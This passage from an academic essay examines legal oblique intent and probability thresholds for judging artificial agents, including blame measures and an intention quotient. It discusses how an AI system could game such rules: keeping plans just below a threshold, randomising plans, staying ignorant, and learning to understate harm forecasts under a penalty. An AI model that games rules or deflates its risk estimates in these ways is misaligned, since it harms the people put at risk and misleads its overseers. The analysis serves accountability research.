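For the other 20, who saw the suitcases first, the classifier did no better than chance at any probability.

Vilares and colleagues take the weak result at 0.5 as a sign that knowledge and recklessness may lie on a continuum. The other results fit that idea less well, because among the three probabilities the classifier could separate, it did worst at 0.2, the one furthest from certainty. The sample was small, and the number of suitcases also changed the picture on the screen, which may explain some of the activity in visual areas. The main limitation for choosing C is that the study tested nothing between 0.5 and 1, where every plausible threshold lies.

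Neither study supplies a value for the threshold, but the sorting experiments give a reason not to rely on jurors to separate nearly certain harms from very likely ones. An artificial agent that calculates q could report it directly, so nobody would need to infer it from a story. That would make a threshold easier to apply, if the agent's own number is the right one to use.

### Whose estimate counts

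The threshold could apply to the agent's own probability estimate, that of a reasonable agent in its position, or that of an observer who knows all the facts. Three constructed variants of the plane case show how these estimates can differ. Except where noted in the table, the owner's bomb works in each variant and nobody could survive without a parachute.

| Case | Owner's estimate of the deaths | Reasonable owner's | Informed observer's |
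|---|---|---|---|
| He believes the plane will fly empty, but hasn't checked | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A mechanic has secretly disabled the bomb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The passengers have parachutes, and he alone has heard that they are all defective | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the owner's estimate gives the right verdict in every case. In the first two, it clears the careless owner but not the unlucky one, as with the empty plane and the fake bomb earlier. In the third, a careful person with the usual information would have expected half the jumps to succeed, but that does not excuse an owner who knew better.

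The courts have relied heavily on the defendant's own view of the facts. Ashton cites the case of Taaffe, who carried cannabis into Britain believing it was currency, and wrongly believed that importing currency was illegal. The courts judged him on the facts as he believed them to be, and he was not guilty because importing currency was no crime.

In practice, the standards are closer together than the table suggests. The more obvious a consequence is, the less a jury will believe a defendant who denies having foreseen it. Jurors can reason this way because they share much of the defendant's experience. Ashton points out that this reasoning fails for algorithms, which vary widely in design and may lack knowledge that every adult has. A court would need experts to explain what a "reasonable algorithm" could have predicted, given the state of the art. That standard would also rise as the technology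 improved, so a forecast once considered reasonable could later count as negligent.

Ashton also sees an advantage in algorithms over people, because someone with access to the system can inspect it. If the agent plans with an explicit model, an engineer can read q from that model. Two common kinds of system offer no such easy way to find q.

### Agents that make no forecasts

A model-free reinforcement learner does not predict the results of its actions, so it has no probability distribution over outcomes to use in the tests. Many such agents have a value function, which estimates the total reward to expect from a situation, but it does not separate the outcomes that make up that total. For example, a value of 60 could come from a delivery worth 100 that is certain to cause damage worth −40, or from a delivery worth 60 that causes no damage.

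One response is that an agent that foresees nothing intends no side effects. But then a developer could avoid any finding of oblique intent by building systems that cannot predict harm, and no one should want to encourage such systems.

Ashton and Franklin propose judging the intentions of a model-free agent together with the environment in which it learned. Suppose a warehouse robot takes a shortcut that crushed a parcel in 970 of 1,000 training runs. One could then set q at 0.97. But if crushed parcels never affected the robot's reward or appeared in its sensor readings, it would have learned the same policy had the shortcut crushed a parcel in only 30 of the runs. The 0.97 would then be an observer's probability that the robot had in no sense taken into account. The proposal is more convincing if the damage lowered the robot's reward and the robot learned that the shortcut was still worth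 taking.

A second model can also supply the missing forecast. Ashton and Franklin describe "shields", programs that sit between a learning agent and its environment and block actions that break a given restriction. A shield often has a model of the world, so it could estimate q and block any action whose side effects exceeded C. They suggest one could regard the shield as a second cognitive system within the agent. On that view, if the shield predicts a near-certain injury but allows the action, the combined system has foreseen the injury, which therefore counts as obliquely intended.

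### When stated confidence and behaviour diverge

A language model has the opposite problem, because it can give several conflicting forecasts. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free some disk space, and the agent considers a command that may delete a customer's backups. When asked for the probability of deletion, it answers 40%. But before running the command, it drafts a message telling the customer that the backups are gone. At C = 0.95, the stated 40% is too low for the deletion to count as intended, but the draft message suggests a much higher estimate.

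Researchers usually assess stated confidence by its calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes, so it does not show whether the forecasts guide a system's actions. A system could give well-calibrated answers when asked and ignore them when it acts, or it could act consistently on badly calibrated probabilities.

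The distinction matters when someone corrects the system's probabilities. Suppose that harm follows in 97% of the cases in which a system puts its probability at 90%. An engineer might replace 0.90 with 0.97, which moves the harm above a threshold of 0.95. The corrected number is better for predicting accidents, but it may be the wrong one for deciding what the system intended, since the engineer, not the system, worked out that the risk was higher. Poor calibration is primarily evidence of bad forecasting, and so of something like negligence. It becomes evidence about intention if the system's other choices fit the higher figure.

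Those choices are hard to interpret without knowing what the system wants. An agent that declines an easy safeguard may think the harm unlikely, or it may not care. The plane's owner would not pay much to save his passengers even if he was certain that they would die. A better test makes the agent's reward depend on its prediction, for example by rewarding it for preparing correctly for whatever happens. If it prepares for the loss of the backups in nearly every trial, it is acting on an estimate higher than 40%.

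### Choosing not to know

Using the agent's own estimate gives the agent a reason to stay ignorant. In a constructed variant, the plane's owner thinks there is a 90% chance that the next flight carries passengers and a 10% chance that it carries only cargo and flies by remote control. He could find out by reading the schedule on his desk. If he doesn't read it, the deaths have a probability of 0.9 and fail both tests at C = 0.95. If he reads it, he will probably learn that there are passengers, and their deaths will then pass both tests.

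On the earlier figures, bombing is worth 90 to him with passengers on board and 100 without, and shopping is worth 1. He would plant the bomb either way, so reading the schedule gains him nothing, and even a tiny penalty for intending the deaths would make him leave it unread. In general, an agent loses less by staying ignorant of a harm when it cares less about that harm.

Courts can handle this case with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which lets them treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it. American lawyers call the jury instruction on this doctrine the ostrich instruction. Under a related rule in the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The owner therefore knows that there are passengers on board, and given that fact their deaths are practically certain.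 The Code thus requires less certainty about existing facts than about future results. The rule does not cover the owner who sincerely believed the plane was empty.

Ashton raises the possibility that algorithms could avoid intending crimes by misjudging how likely those crimes are, and warns that an algorithm might learn a model of the world that suits its own objectives. Training could cause this even if the system has no motive to avoid blame. Suppose developers penalise a system in training whenever it acts on a plan to which it assigns more than a 95% chance of harm. The system can reduce the penalty by abandoning such plans or by lowering its forecasts. If its forecasts fall to 94% while harm still follows 97% of those plans, the training has taught it to underestimate the risk. Developers can check for this by comparing forecasts with results before and after they introduce the penalty,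 and can guard against it by ensuring that the penalty doesn't affect the forecasting model.

People can also deliberately prevent their systems from forecasting harm. Ashton mentions environmental prosecutions in which American agencies used the doctrine of wilful blindness against company officers who had shielded themselves by delegating to subordinates. A firm that removed harm forecasts from its system because they might be used as evidence against it would be doing much the same.

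## The jump at the threshold and graded alternatives

Even when forecasts are honest, a fixed threshold can classify nearly identical cases differently. Suppose two men bomb their own planes for the insurance, and each plane carries a few parachutes. The first man puts the probability that everyone on board dies at 0.949, and the second puts it at 0.951. If the threshold C is 0.95, the second man counts as intending the deaths and the first does not. Yet if both estimates are accurate, a thousand bombings of the second kind would kill everyone on board in only about two more cases than a thousand of the first.

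Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, calls rules like this bumpy. In a bumpy relationship, a gradual change in the input sometimes does nothing to the output and sometimes has a dramatic effect, as with an ordinary light switch. In a smooth one, a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. In Arkansas, for example, someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school may get ten years on top of the usual sentence, while someone who sells them at 1,001 feet gets nothing extra. The threshold C is also bumpy. Raising the probability of a death from 0.1 to 0.949 changes nothing, and neither does raising it from 0.951 to 1, but raising it from 0.949 to 0.951 makes the death count as intended.

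Both main theories of punishment would treat the two men almost alike. Retributivists want punishment to match the seriousness of the offence, and the men are almost equally culpable. Consequentialists want punishment to do the most good, for instance by keeping dangerous people in prison, and the men are almost equally dangerous. Kolber adds that a theory can look bumpy just because someone has left out a relevant input. A defender of the threshold might say that certainty is such an input, since it rules out hope. But both men have nearly the same small room for hope, so this argument would put the jump at certainty itself, which almost no real case would reach.

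Replacing the number with a phrase such as "virtually certain" does not remove the jump either. A law can forbid driving above sixty miles per hour or driving at an unsafe speed. If the penalty is a flat $100, both versions treat slightly and wildly excessive speeds alike. A fine of $10 for each mile per hour above the limit rises much more smoothly with speed.

### An agent that stops exactly at the threshold

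Whether a human defendant falls above or below the threshold is mostly a matter of luck. People rarely know the probability of a side effect to within a few percentage points, and they can't adjust a plan finely enough to keep that probability below the threshold. An agent that calculates probabilities and searches for the most profitable permitted plan can estimate the risk that precisely and adjust its plan to stay below the threshold.

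In a constructed example, an automated system at a quarry chooses the size of an explosive charge. A larger charge loosens more stone but is also more likely to crack the wall of a nearby house. If q is the probability of a crack, the profit is 100q, and the largest charge available gives q = 0.99. The crack itself adds nothing to the profit, so it is a side effect. Every charge is certain to loosen the expected amount of stone, so the action test and the success test both compare q with C.

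Without any rule, the system picks the largest charge and earns 99. If it may not obliquely intend the damage and C is 0.95, it picks the charge with q exactly 0.95, because under Ashton's inequalities the damage is obliquely intended only if its probability is *above* C. It then earns 95, and the probability of a cracked wall is 0.04 lower than without the rule.

A harsher sanction would not help. Suppose the system may exceed C but pays a fixed penalty if it does. Staying at 0.95 costs it 4 in lost profit, so any penalty above 4 keeps it there, and raising the penalty further has no effect. Making C vague helps only a little. If the system assigns equal probability to every threshold between 0.90 and 1, each extra 0.01 of risk in that range earns it 1 and adds a 10% chance of the penalty, so with a penalty of 20 it stops at 0.90.

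If the penalty is instead proportional to risk, the system pays kq and its net profit is (100 − k)q. It still picks the largest charge when k is below 100, and it does not blast at all when k is above 100. So there is still a jump, but it comes where the penalty for the damage exceeds the value of the stone. That is a sensible place for it if k equals what a cracked wall costs the neighbour.

A proportional penalty produces a gradual response when returns diminish. Suppose the profit is 200q − 100q², so that each increase in the charge adds less profit than the one before.

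| Rule | Probability of damage the system chooses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| No plan above C = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Penalty of 50q | 0.75 |
| Penalty of 100q | 0.50 |
| Penalty of 150q | 0.25 |

Obeying the threshold now costs the system only 0.24 in profit, which shows how little the rule asks of it.

A proportional penalty also has a drawback, because it discourages harm without forbidding it. A system would still take an action that was nearly certain to kill someone if the gain outweighed the penalty. For grave harms, a designer might therefore prefer a cap on risk, but the cap would have to be far below any plausible threshold for intention.

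This problem is less serious in criminal law, which has other offences that apply below the threshold. Someone who foresees a death as just short of virtually certain may escape a murder conviction in England but can still be guilty of manslaughter. The Model Penal Code would treat a human operator who took the quarry's risk as reckless if the risk was unjustifiable. An artificial agent whose only instruction is not to damage houses intentionally has no such rule below the threshold, so it can take a risk of 0.95 without restriction.

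Bunching does leave a trace. If an agent's plans cluster at 0.95 and few lie just above it, the rule is probably shaping them. Comparing the agent's forecasts with the results then shows whether it has reduced its risks or only its forecasts. (Randomising between a safer plan and a riskier one is another way of getting below C.)

### Whether verdicts need a sharp line

Defenders of a threshold can reply that the law draws sharp lines everywhere and that verdicts have to be binary. Kolber accepts that there are reasons for some bumpiness. Clear categories make trials cheaper, limit officials' discretion and give people notice of what the law forbids. The last reason applies fairly strongly to artificial agents, since engineers need to know in advance which plans a system may carry out.

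But a line need not have such large effects. A court can adjust fines and prison terms along a spectrum, so someone who barely crosses a line can receive an only slightly harsher sentence than someone who falls just short of it. In the plane case, a court could still find that the second man intended the deaths and the first did not, provided that it gave them similar sentences.

That remedy is not always available. In *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, Eisenberg starts from the premise that smooth relationships are preferable but finds serious doctrinal and practical obstacles to achieving them. One obstacle is that the way the law sorts conduct into classes is open to dispute and creates jumps that are hard to remove. Intention is one such class. If near-certain side effects counted as intended under the Law Commission's 2026 proposal, the second man would receive a mandatory life sentence,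 and no judge could bring it closer to the first man's sentence.

For artificial agents, whether a verdict requires a threshold depends on what the verdict is used for. A filter that checks plans has to allow or block each one, so it needs a threshold. A training penalty or an award of damages can take any value, so the need for a verdict is not a reason to make it jump at a threshold.

Kolber mentions a possible consequentialist argument for jumps. People may not notice small increases in a sentence and so may not be deterred by them, in which case a sudden large increase could work better. This supports jumps in rules for people, but an agent that calculates its penalties takes every increase into account, however small.

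### Degrees of blame

The paper that supplied much of the formalism for direct intent also contains a graded measure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness, a number from 0 to 1 that does not depend on whether the agent intended the outcome. Let a be the action, a′ an alternative and X = x the bad outcome. The first ingredient is how much more probable the action made the outcome:

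δ = max(0, P(X = x | a) − P(X = x | a′))

The second is a discount for how costly the alternative would have been. With c for the cost of an action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] ÷ N

The number N must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger it is, the less the discount matters. The overall degree is the highest value of this figure across all the alternatives.

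Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the discount with the example of Bob, who could save Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing, and Tom dies. Bob's choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, so δ is 1, but people do not usually blame someone for refusing to give up their life. If Bob's death has a cost of 95 and N is 100, figures chosen here for illustration, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.05.

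The two men with parachutes on board could instead go shopping, which kills nobody and takes no effort, so their degrees of blameworthiness are 0.949 and 0.951. If the alternative had required an effort of 20 from each of them, with N at 100, the figures would be about 0.759 and 0.761. In both versions, a difference of 0.002 in risk changes the degree of blameworthiness by at most 0.002. The quarry system gains little by stopping at C, because its degree of blameworthiness falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. A penalty proportional to this degree would be the penalty of kq described earlier, since not blasting is safe and takes no effort.

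Forgone profit does not appear to count as a cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of cost variables partly to the modeller, but they require that no action make the agent better off through those variables. Planting the bomb makes the plane's owner better off through the payout, so he cannot reduce his blame by citing the payout he would have forgone by going shopping.

Like the comparative test, the measure excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway. In one example, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of 0.2. An agent that does not pull the lever has no blame for the five deaths. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, the agent's blame for the sixth is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

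As with the rival's bomb, this can excuse someone who causes a death that would have happened anyway. Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black is certain to succeed in the model, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is zero, even though he intends to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody could be certain of such a backup in realistic cases, and any doubt makes the degree positive.

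This measure cannot replace oblique intent outright, because it grades blameworthiness rather than intent. By this definition, an agent that diverts a trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy for the one death, however good its reasons. The probabilities also need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not use the low estimate of risk made by a driver who has had several beers, and they would judge a doctor who never read a drug's warnings by the probabilities the doctor should have had. The measure therefore covers negligence as well as knowledge. This may be no loss for someone who accepts only the parity claim, because the measure could set the penalty for a foreseen harm without anyone having to decide whether the harm was intended.

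### The intention quotient

A second graded measure compares what an agent did with the most and least harmful things it could have done. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* introduced it in 2023, and *Towards Responsible AI*, the 2025 doctoral thesis of that paper's first author, Filip Cano Córdoba, develops it further. Both model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the available actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

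For any state and any outcome, software can calculate three probabilities. P_max is the probability of reaching the outcome under the policy most likely to bring it about, P_min is the probability under the policy least likely to, and P_π is the probability under the agent's actual policy. Two numbers follow:

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) ÷ (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. The quotient measures how close the agent came to making the outcome as likely as possible. If a car could make the risk of a collision anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and its actual policy gives a risk of 0.7, its agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and its quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

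An incident usually involves a sequence of states. The overall agency is the plain average across them, while the overall quotient is an average weighted by agency, so moments when the agent could do little have less effect on it. If the quotient is 0.9 at a moment when agency is 0.8, and 0.1 at a later moment when agency is 0.2, the weighted average is 0.74, whereas a plain average would be 0.5.

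Three thresholds turn these averages into a verdict. The experiments use 0.5 for agency, and 0.25 and 0.75 for the quotient.

| Agency | Quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | At least 0.75 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| At least 0.5 | At most 0.25 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |
| At least 0.5 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Not enough evidence |
| Below 0.5 | Any | Not enough evidence |

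*Towards Responsible AI* calls these values "reasonable arbitrary choices" and says that the people affected should ideally agree on them beforehand. It also suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, so that a criminal case would use stricter thresholds than a civil one. This confuses the two probabilities that a court has to distinguish. Raising the upper threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 requires the agent to have come closer to maximising the harm, but it does not make anyone more certain about how close the agent came.

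When there is not enough evidence, the method looks at similar scenarios. An expert can propose them by asking, for example, what the car would have done if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. Software can also generate them by varying background conditions within set ranges or by using a measure of distance between states. The method adds the new scenarios to the original, recalculates the averages, and repeats this until it reaches a verdict or a preset limit.

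### Three drivers and one collision

The main test of the method is a simulated collision. A car approaches a crosswalk on a slippery road, a parked truck hides a pedestrian, and the car hits the pedestrian as they cross. The model has about 120,000 states. At each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast, with uncertain effects on its speed. The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because otherwise P_min could come from a car that stayed parked, which would make almost any driving look dangerous.

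In the original sequence of events, the car's quotient was 0.73 and its agency only 0.18. It had done close to the worst it could, but on a slippery road with a blocked view nothing it did would have made much difference, so the result was inconclusive. The method then generated scenarios in batches of five, varying where the road was slippery and how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped out, and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the averages over five runs were 0.84 for the quotient and 0.50 for agency, just enough to count the behaviour as intentional.

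*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* also reports results for two other drivers in the same collision. According to the thesis, the first driver was programmed to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if the opportunity arose, the second to ignore the pedestrian, and the third to drive cautiously.

| Driver | Scenarios | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
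|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

The scores fit the way the drivers were built, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one street and three handmade drivers. The thesis says a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's own judgements of intention.

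A quotient in the undecided zone can mean either that there is too little evidence or that the agent's behaviour is truly in between. The reckless driver is an example of the second. After 100 scenarios, its agency was well above the threshold and its quotient seemed to be settling at about 0.53. More evidence would not have moved the quotient, because the driver really does fall between trying to hit people and trying to avoid them. "Not enough evidence" is therefore a poor label for this driver. The thesis suggests that a middling quotient can indicate recklessness or negligence, which would be a better one.

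A similar zone around C would soften the jump. If a harm counted as intended above 0.98 and as unintended below 0.90, the cases of the two men with parachutes on board would both be undecided. Nearly identical agents would never get opposite verdicts, though one might get a verdict and the other none. But the rule would also have to specify how to treat agents in the zone. If they go free, the quarry system will choose a risk of 0.98. If they face a lesser penalty, the zone becomes an intermediate grade of fault, much like recklessness.

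### How the quotient scores a side effect

Despite the reckless driver's middling score, the earlier point still holds that probabilities alone cannot separate aims from side effects, as a hypothetical case shows. A delivery robot can cut across a neighbour's flower bed, which crushes the flowers with probability 0.98, or take the path, where it strays onto them with probability 0.02. It could also drive back and forth over the bed until it was certain to have crushed them. The robot's only goal is speed, so it cuts across.

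At the moment of choice, P_max is 1, P_min is 0.02 and P_π is 0.98. Agency is therefore 0.98, and the quotient is 0.96 ÷ 0.98, also about 0.98. Both are far above the thresholds, so under this method they are evidence that the robot intended to crush the flowers. A robot that wanted to ruin the garden and chose the same route would get the same score. The reckless driver scored lower only because ignoring the pedestrian left the probability of a collision well below its maximum.

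Further scenarios could distinguish the two robots. If the flower bed were beside the path instead of on the shortcut, the hurried robot would still take the shortcut and leave the flowers alone, while the vandal would go to the flowers. But the method uses further scenarios only when the original is inconclusive, and this one is conclusive. Even if it did use them here, two of its ways of generating scenarios keep only those that end in the harm, which would exclude the hurried robot's harmless trip.

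*Towards Responsible AI* accepts a result of this kind. It gives the example of a faulty car that reads speed limit signs of 30 as 80 and speeds through slow areas. The method may classify this as intentional, and the thesis defends the classification because, for other road users, the car is functionally equivalent to one that means to speed. That is a reasonable basis for holding a manufacturer to account, but a weaker one for attributing intention, because two agents that do the same harm today may behave differently once someone moves the flowers or corrects the misreading.

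When an agent has only two options, the quotient is always 1 for the more dangerous option and 0 for the safer one, so the verdict depends only on the agency threshold. Setting that threshold at 0.5 reintroduces a probability threshold of one half. If the surgeon's operation has a 60% chance of causing deafness and the only alternative is doing nothing, the quotient is 1 and agency is 0.6. The method would find evidence that the surgeon intended the deafness, unless the modeller first excluded doing nothing from the comparison.

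The measures disagree about several of the earlier cases. In this table, when the father in the burning house throws his daughter out, the fall has a 0.98 probability of killing her, but she would certainly die if she stayed.

| Side effect | Ashton's tests, C = 0.95 | Degree of blameworthiness | Quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, foreseen at 0.949 | Not intended | 0.949 | 1 | 0.949 |
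| Deaths, foreseen at 0.951 | Intended | 0.951 | 1 | 0.951 |
| Deaths, bomb that works 1.5% of the time | Intended | 0.015 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Crushed flowers | Intended | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Deafness from the operation | Not intended | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Daughter's death | Not intended | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Both graded measures handle the father's case well. He made his daughter's death slightly less likely, so he has no blame for it, and his quotient is zero, the lowest possible value. His agency is too small for a verdict, but if the window were lower, his agency would be larger and his quotient would still be zero.

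The two methods treat the unreliable bomb differently. Its owner's degree of blameworthiness is only 0.015, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula has no counterpart to the success test. A penalty in proportion to this degree would be very small. The quotient method yields no verdict at first, since his agency is 0.015. But if investigators may vary the bomb's reliability as they varied the slipperiness of the road, they will find that he would plant a reliable bomb too. His agency then rises with the bomb's reliability, while his quotient stays at 1.

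## Randomised policies and accumulated risks

An agent can also bring the probability of a side effect below the threshold C without making any of its plans safer. It can do this with a stochastic policy, which chooses at random between a dangerous plan and a safe one, with fixed probabilities. In a made-up example, an automated farm system's only goal is to rid an orchard of aphids. Spraying pesticide always works, but as a side effect it kills the neighbour's bees with probability 0.99. Releasing ladybirds, which eat aphids, works half the time and never harms the bees.

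With C at 0.95, a system that always sprays obliquely intends those deaths. Suppose instead that it sprays with probability 0.9 and releases ladybirds with probability 0.1. If one applies the action test to the whole policy, the deaths have a probability of

0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891

The policy gets rid of the aphids with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The bees die only if the system sprays, and spraying always works, so the probability that the bees die and the aphids go is still 0.891. The success test therefore gives

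0.891 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.938

Both figures are below 0.95, so the policy triggers neither test. Across a thousand orchards, it would still kill the bees in about 891. The system could spray in as many as 92% of orchards without triggering the success test.

Mixing plans helps an agent evade the success test only if the safe plan often achieves the aim. If ladybirds worked one time in ten, the mixed policy would succeed with probability 0.91, and the success test would give about 0.979. The plane's owner could toss a coin to decide between bombing and shopping, which would halve the probability of the deaths. But shopping never brings him the insurance money, so the deaths would remain certain given the payout. Randomising therefore most helps agents with a good safe alternative, who have the least excuse for the dangerous plan.

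### Before and after the draw

Whether the farm system intends the bees' deaths depends on when one assesses their probability. The mixed policy gives these results:

| When one assesses the probability | Action test | Success test | Verdict at C = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the random draw | 0.891 | 0.938 | Not intended |
| After the draw, if the system will spray | 0.99 | 0.99 | Intended |
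| After the draw, if it will release ladybirds | 0 | 0 | Not intended |
| In a full setting where it sprays and the bees die | 1 | 1 | Intended |
| In a full setting where it sprays and the bees live | 0 | 0 | Not intended |

Ashton's two formal versions differ on this point. The version for causal models sets the action directly, so the probability of the deaths given spraying is 0.99. The version for influence diagrams uses the policy, which may assign probabilities to actions, so its action test gives 0.891. On one reading, its success test still counts the deaths as intended. In the plane example, Ashton counts the decision to plant the bomb as one of the intended results. If the decision to spray is also an intended result, the probability of the deaths given that decision is 0.99.

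Ward and colleagues model randomness in a way that helps to settle which assessment to use. Their policies must be deterministic, so they represent an agent that acts at random by giving it a private random seed, an extra unexplained factor that it can observe. The farm system's seed could be a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, with the policy "spray unless the number is 10". The seed is part of the setting, as is whatever determines whether the pesticide reaches the hives, and the system observes the seed before it acts.

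The test should treat a random draw like any other observation. Suppose a second system sprays on dry days and releases ladybirds on wet ones, and nine days in ten are dry. On a dry day, it knows that it is about to spray and that the bees will almost certainly die. The fact that it would have left them alone if it had rained is no defence. A system that has drawn a 4 is in the same position, so the test should not average over the numbers it might have drawn.

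The test should therefore use what the agent knows when it acts. If o stands for everything it has observed, the action test becomes

P(X = x | a, o) > C

and the success test adds the intended result to the conditions. This matters even for agents that never randomise. Suppose pesticide kills the bees with probability 0.99 in a wind and 0.2 in still air, and half of all days are windy. The average is 0.595, but a system that has read its wind gauge and sprays in a wind foresees a probability of 0.99. Ashton's formula for causal models gives this answer if its probabilities are the ones the agent holds at the moment of acting.

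A full setting removes all uncertainty, so every outcome has a probability of 0 or 1. Any value of C then gives the same verdict, and a careful driver who hits a child running into the road counts as having intended it. The owner whose bomb a mechanic had secretly disabled would not count as having intended the passengers' deaths, although he was sure that they would die. Ward and colleagues give their verdicts setting by setting, but they first compare expected utilities, which average over all the settings. A threshold rule could work similarly, using the agent's probability to decide whether a harm meets the threshold and the setting to decide whether it happened.

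### The costs of judging by the act

An agent can exploit this rule by letting a device make the random choice. Suppose the farm system starts a machine that sprays with probability 0.9 and otherwise releases ladybirds. The system's last act is to start the machine, and the probability of the deaths given that act is only 0.891. One remedy is to treat the device as part of the agent when the agent uses it to make its choices.

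It is not always obvious, though, which parts of a system count as the agent. A language model's network computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and separate software usually draws one at random. Each drawn token becomes part of the network's input, so the network can still affect what follows, even if someone could argue that it never chooses anything. A model that has written half of a command to delete a customer's files can still stop, and the probability of the loss given what it has already written may be far higher than it was before the first word. It is therefore sensible to assess the probability at the last point at which the system could still change course.

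Judging each act separately gives credit for restraint only through the number of verdicts. A system that sprays in 900 orchards out of 1,000 does less harm than one that sprays in all of them. Each spraying gets the same verdict, but the first system is judged for 900 sprayings and the second for 1,000. That seems fair, because the neighbours whose bees died gain nothing from the random decisions not to spray elsewhere.

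Fair lotteries are a harder case. Suppose officials can save a town from a flood only by diverting the water onto one of two farms, and they toss a coin to decide which. Before the toss, each farmer has an even chance of losing the crop. After it, the officials know whose crop they are about to ruin, so they obliquely intend that loss. The fairness of the toss belongs in their justification, because it doesn't change what they foresee when they open the gates.

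If the penalty is proportional to risk, its expected value is the same whenever the risk is assessed. Suppose the penalty is k for a certain harm. Before the draw, the farm system's penalty for the mixed policy is 0.891k. After the draw, it is 0.99k with probability 0.9 and zero otherwise, which again averages 0.891k. In full settings, it is k in 89.1% of cases. The assessments differ about intention only because 0.938 and 0.99 fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

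### Small risks over many acts and many people

Averaging over a random draw can bring a near-certain harm below C, but grouping many acts together can raise their combined risk above C even when each act's risk is slight. Suppose each trip by a company's automated vans has an independent 0.001 chance of damaging a parked car. The probability of at least one damaged car in n trips is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

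| Trips | Probability of at least one damaged car | Expected number of damaging trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 10 |

The accumulated probability of damage passes 0.95 at trip 2,995. The van system therefore counts as intending some damage if we assess a few months of trips together, but not if we assess each trip separately, although it drives just as carefully in both cases.

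A risk can also be small because it is spread over many people. Suppose a man tests a rifle by firing one shot into a crowd of 100. The bullet is certain to hit exactly one person, and each person's risk is 0.01. Applying the rule to each person separately would imply that the man does not intend to hit anybody, which is absurd, since he knows that he will hit somebody. The rule therefore has to apply to the outcome "somebody is hit", which has a probability of 1.

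But "some car is damaged" is also nearly certain over 3,000 trips. The shot, unlike the trips, is a single act. A rule that assesses each act separately, but considers all of that act's possible victims together, gives the right verdict in both cases. However, applying the rule requires a way to determine what counts as a single act.

### The lottery paradox

Combining outcomes causes a different problem when each one is nearly certain, as it did with the deaths of the two pilots. The more outcomes there are, the further the probability of all of them falls below the probability of each one. If an action has a 0.95 probability of causing each of ten independent harms, the probability that it causes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Reports containing many claims raise the same problem. In some versions of the problem, the combined outcome is impossible.

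These cases resemble the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. If it is rational to believe anything with a probability above 0.95, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If rational beliefs can be combined, it is also rational to believe that every ticket will lose, which everyone knows is false. Raising the threshold does not help, because the problem returns in a larger lottery. With a threshold of 0.999, it returns in any lottery with more than 1,000 tickets.

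The equivalent for side effects is a blast that will break 99 of the 100 windows in a street, chosen at random. Each window has a 0.99 chance of breaking and would not break without the blast, so its breaking passes both the action test and the comparative test at C = 0.95. The agent therefore obliquely intends to break each window, even though it knows that it cannot break them all.

As with the pilots, this is a much bigger problem for the identity claim than for the parity claim. After the blast, 99 owners can each complain that the agent was almost certain to break their window, and the owner of the unbroken window has lost nothing.

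### Two skiers and one bullet

Philosophers have used accumulated risks to argue against probability thresholds in ethics. They target absolutism, the view that some kinds of act, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. Absolutists need a rule for acts that may or may not be of a forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three. The first forbids any act that might be of that kind, which would rule out almost everything. The second forbids an act only if it is certain to be of that kind, so it would permit almost everything. The third forbids acts whose probability of being of that kind exceeds a threshold, t. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the related proposal that agents ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, which would give absolutists usable guidance about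 risk.

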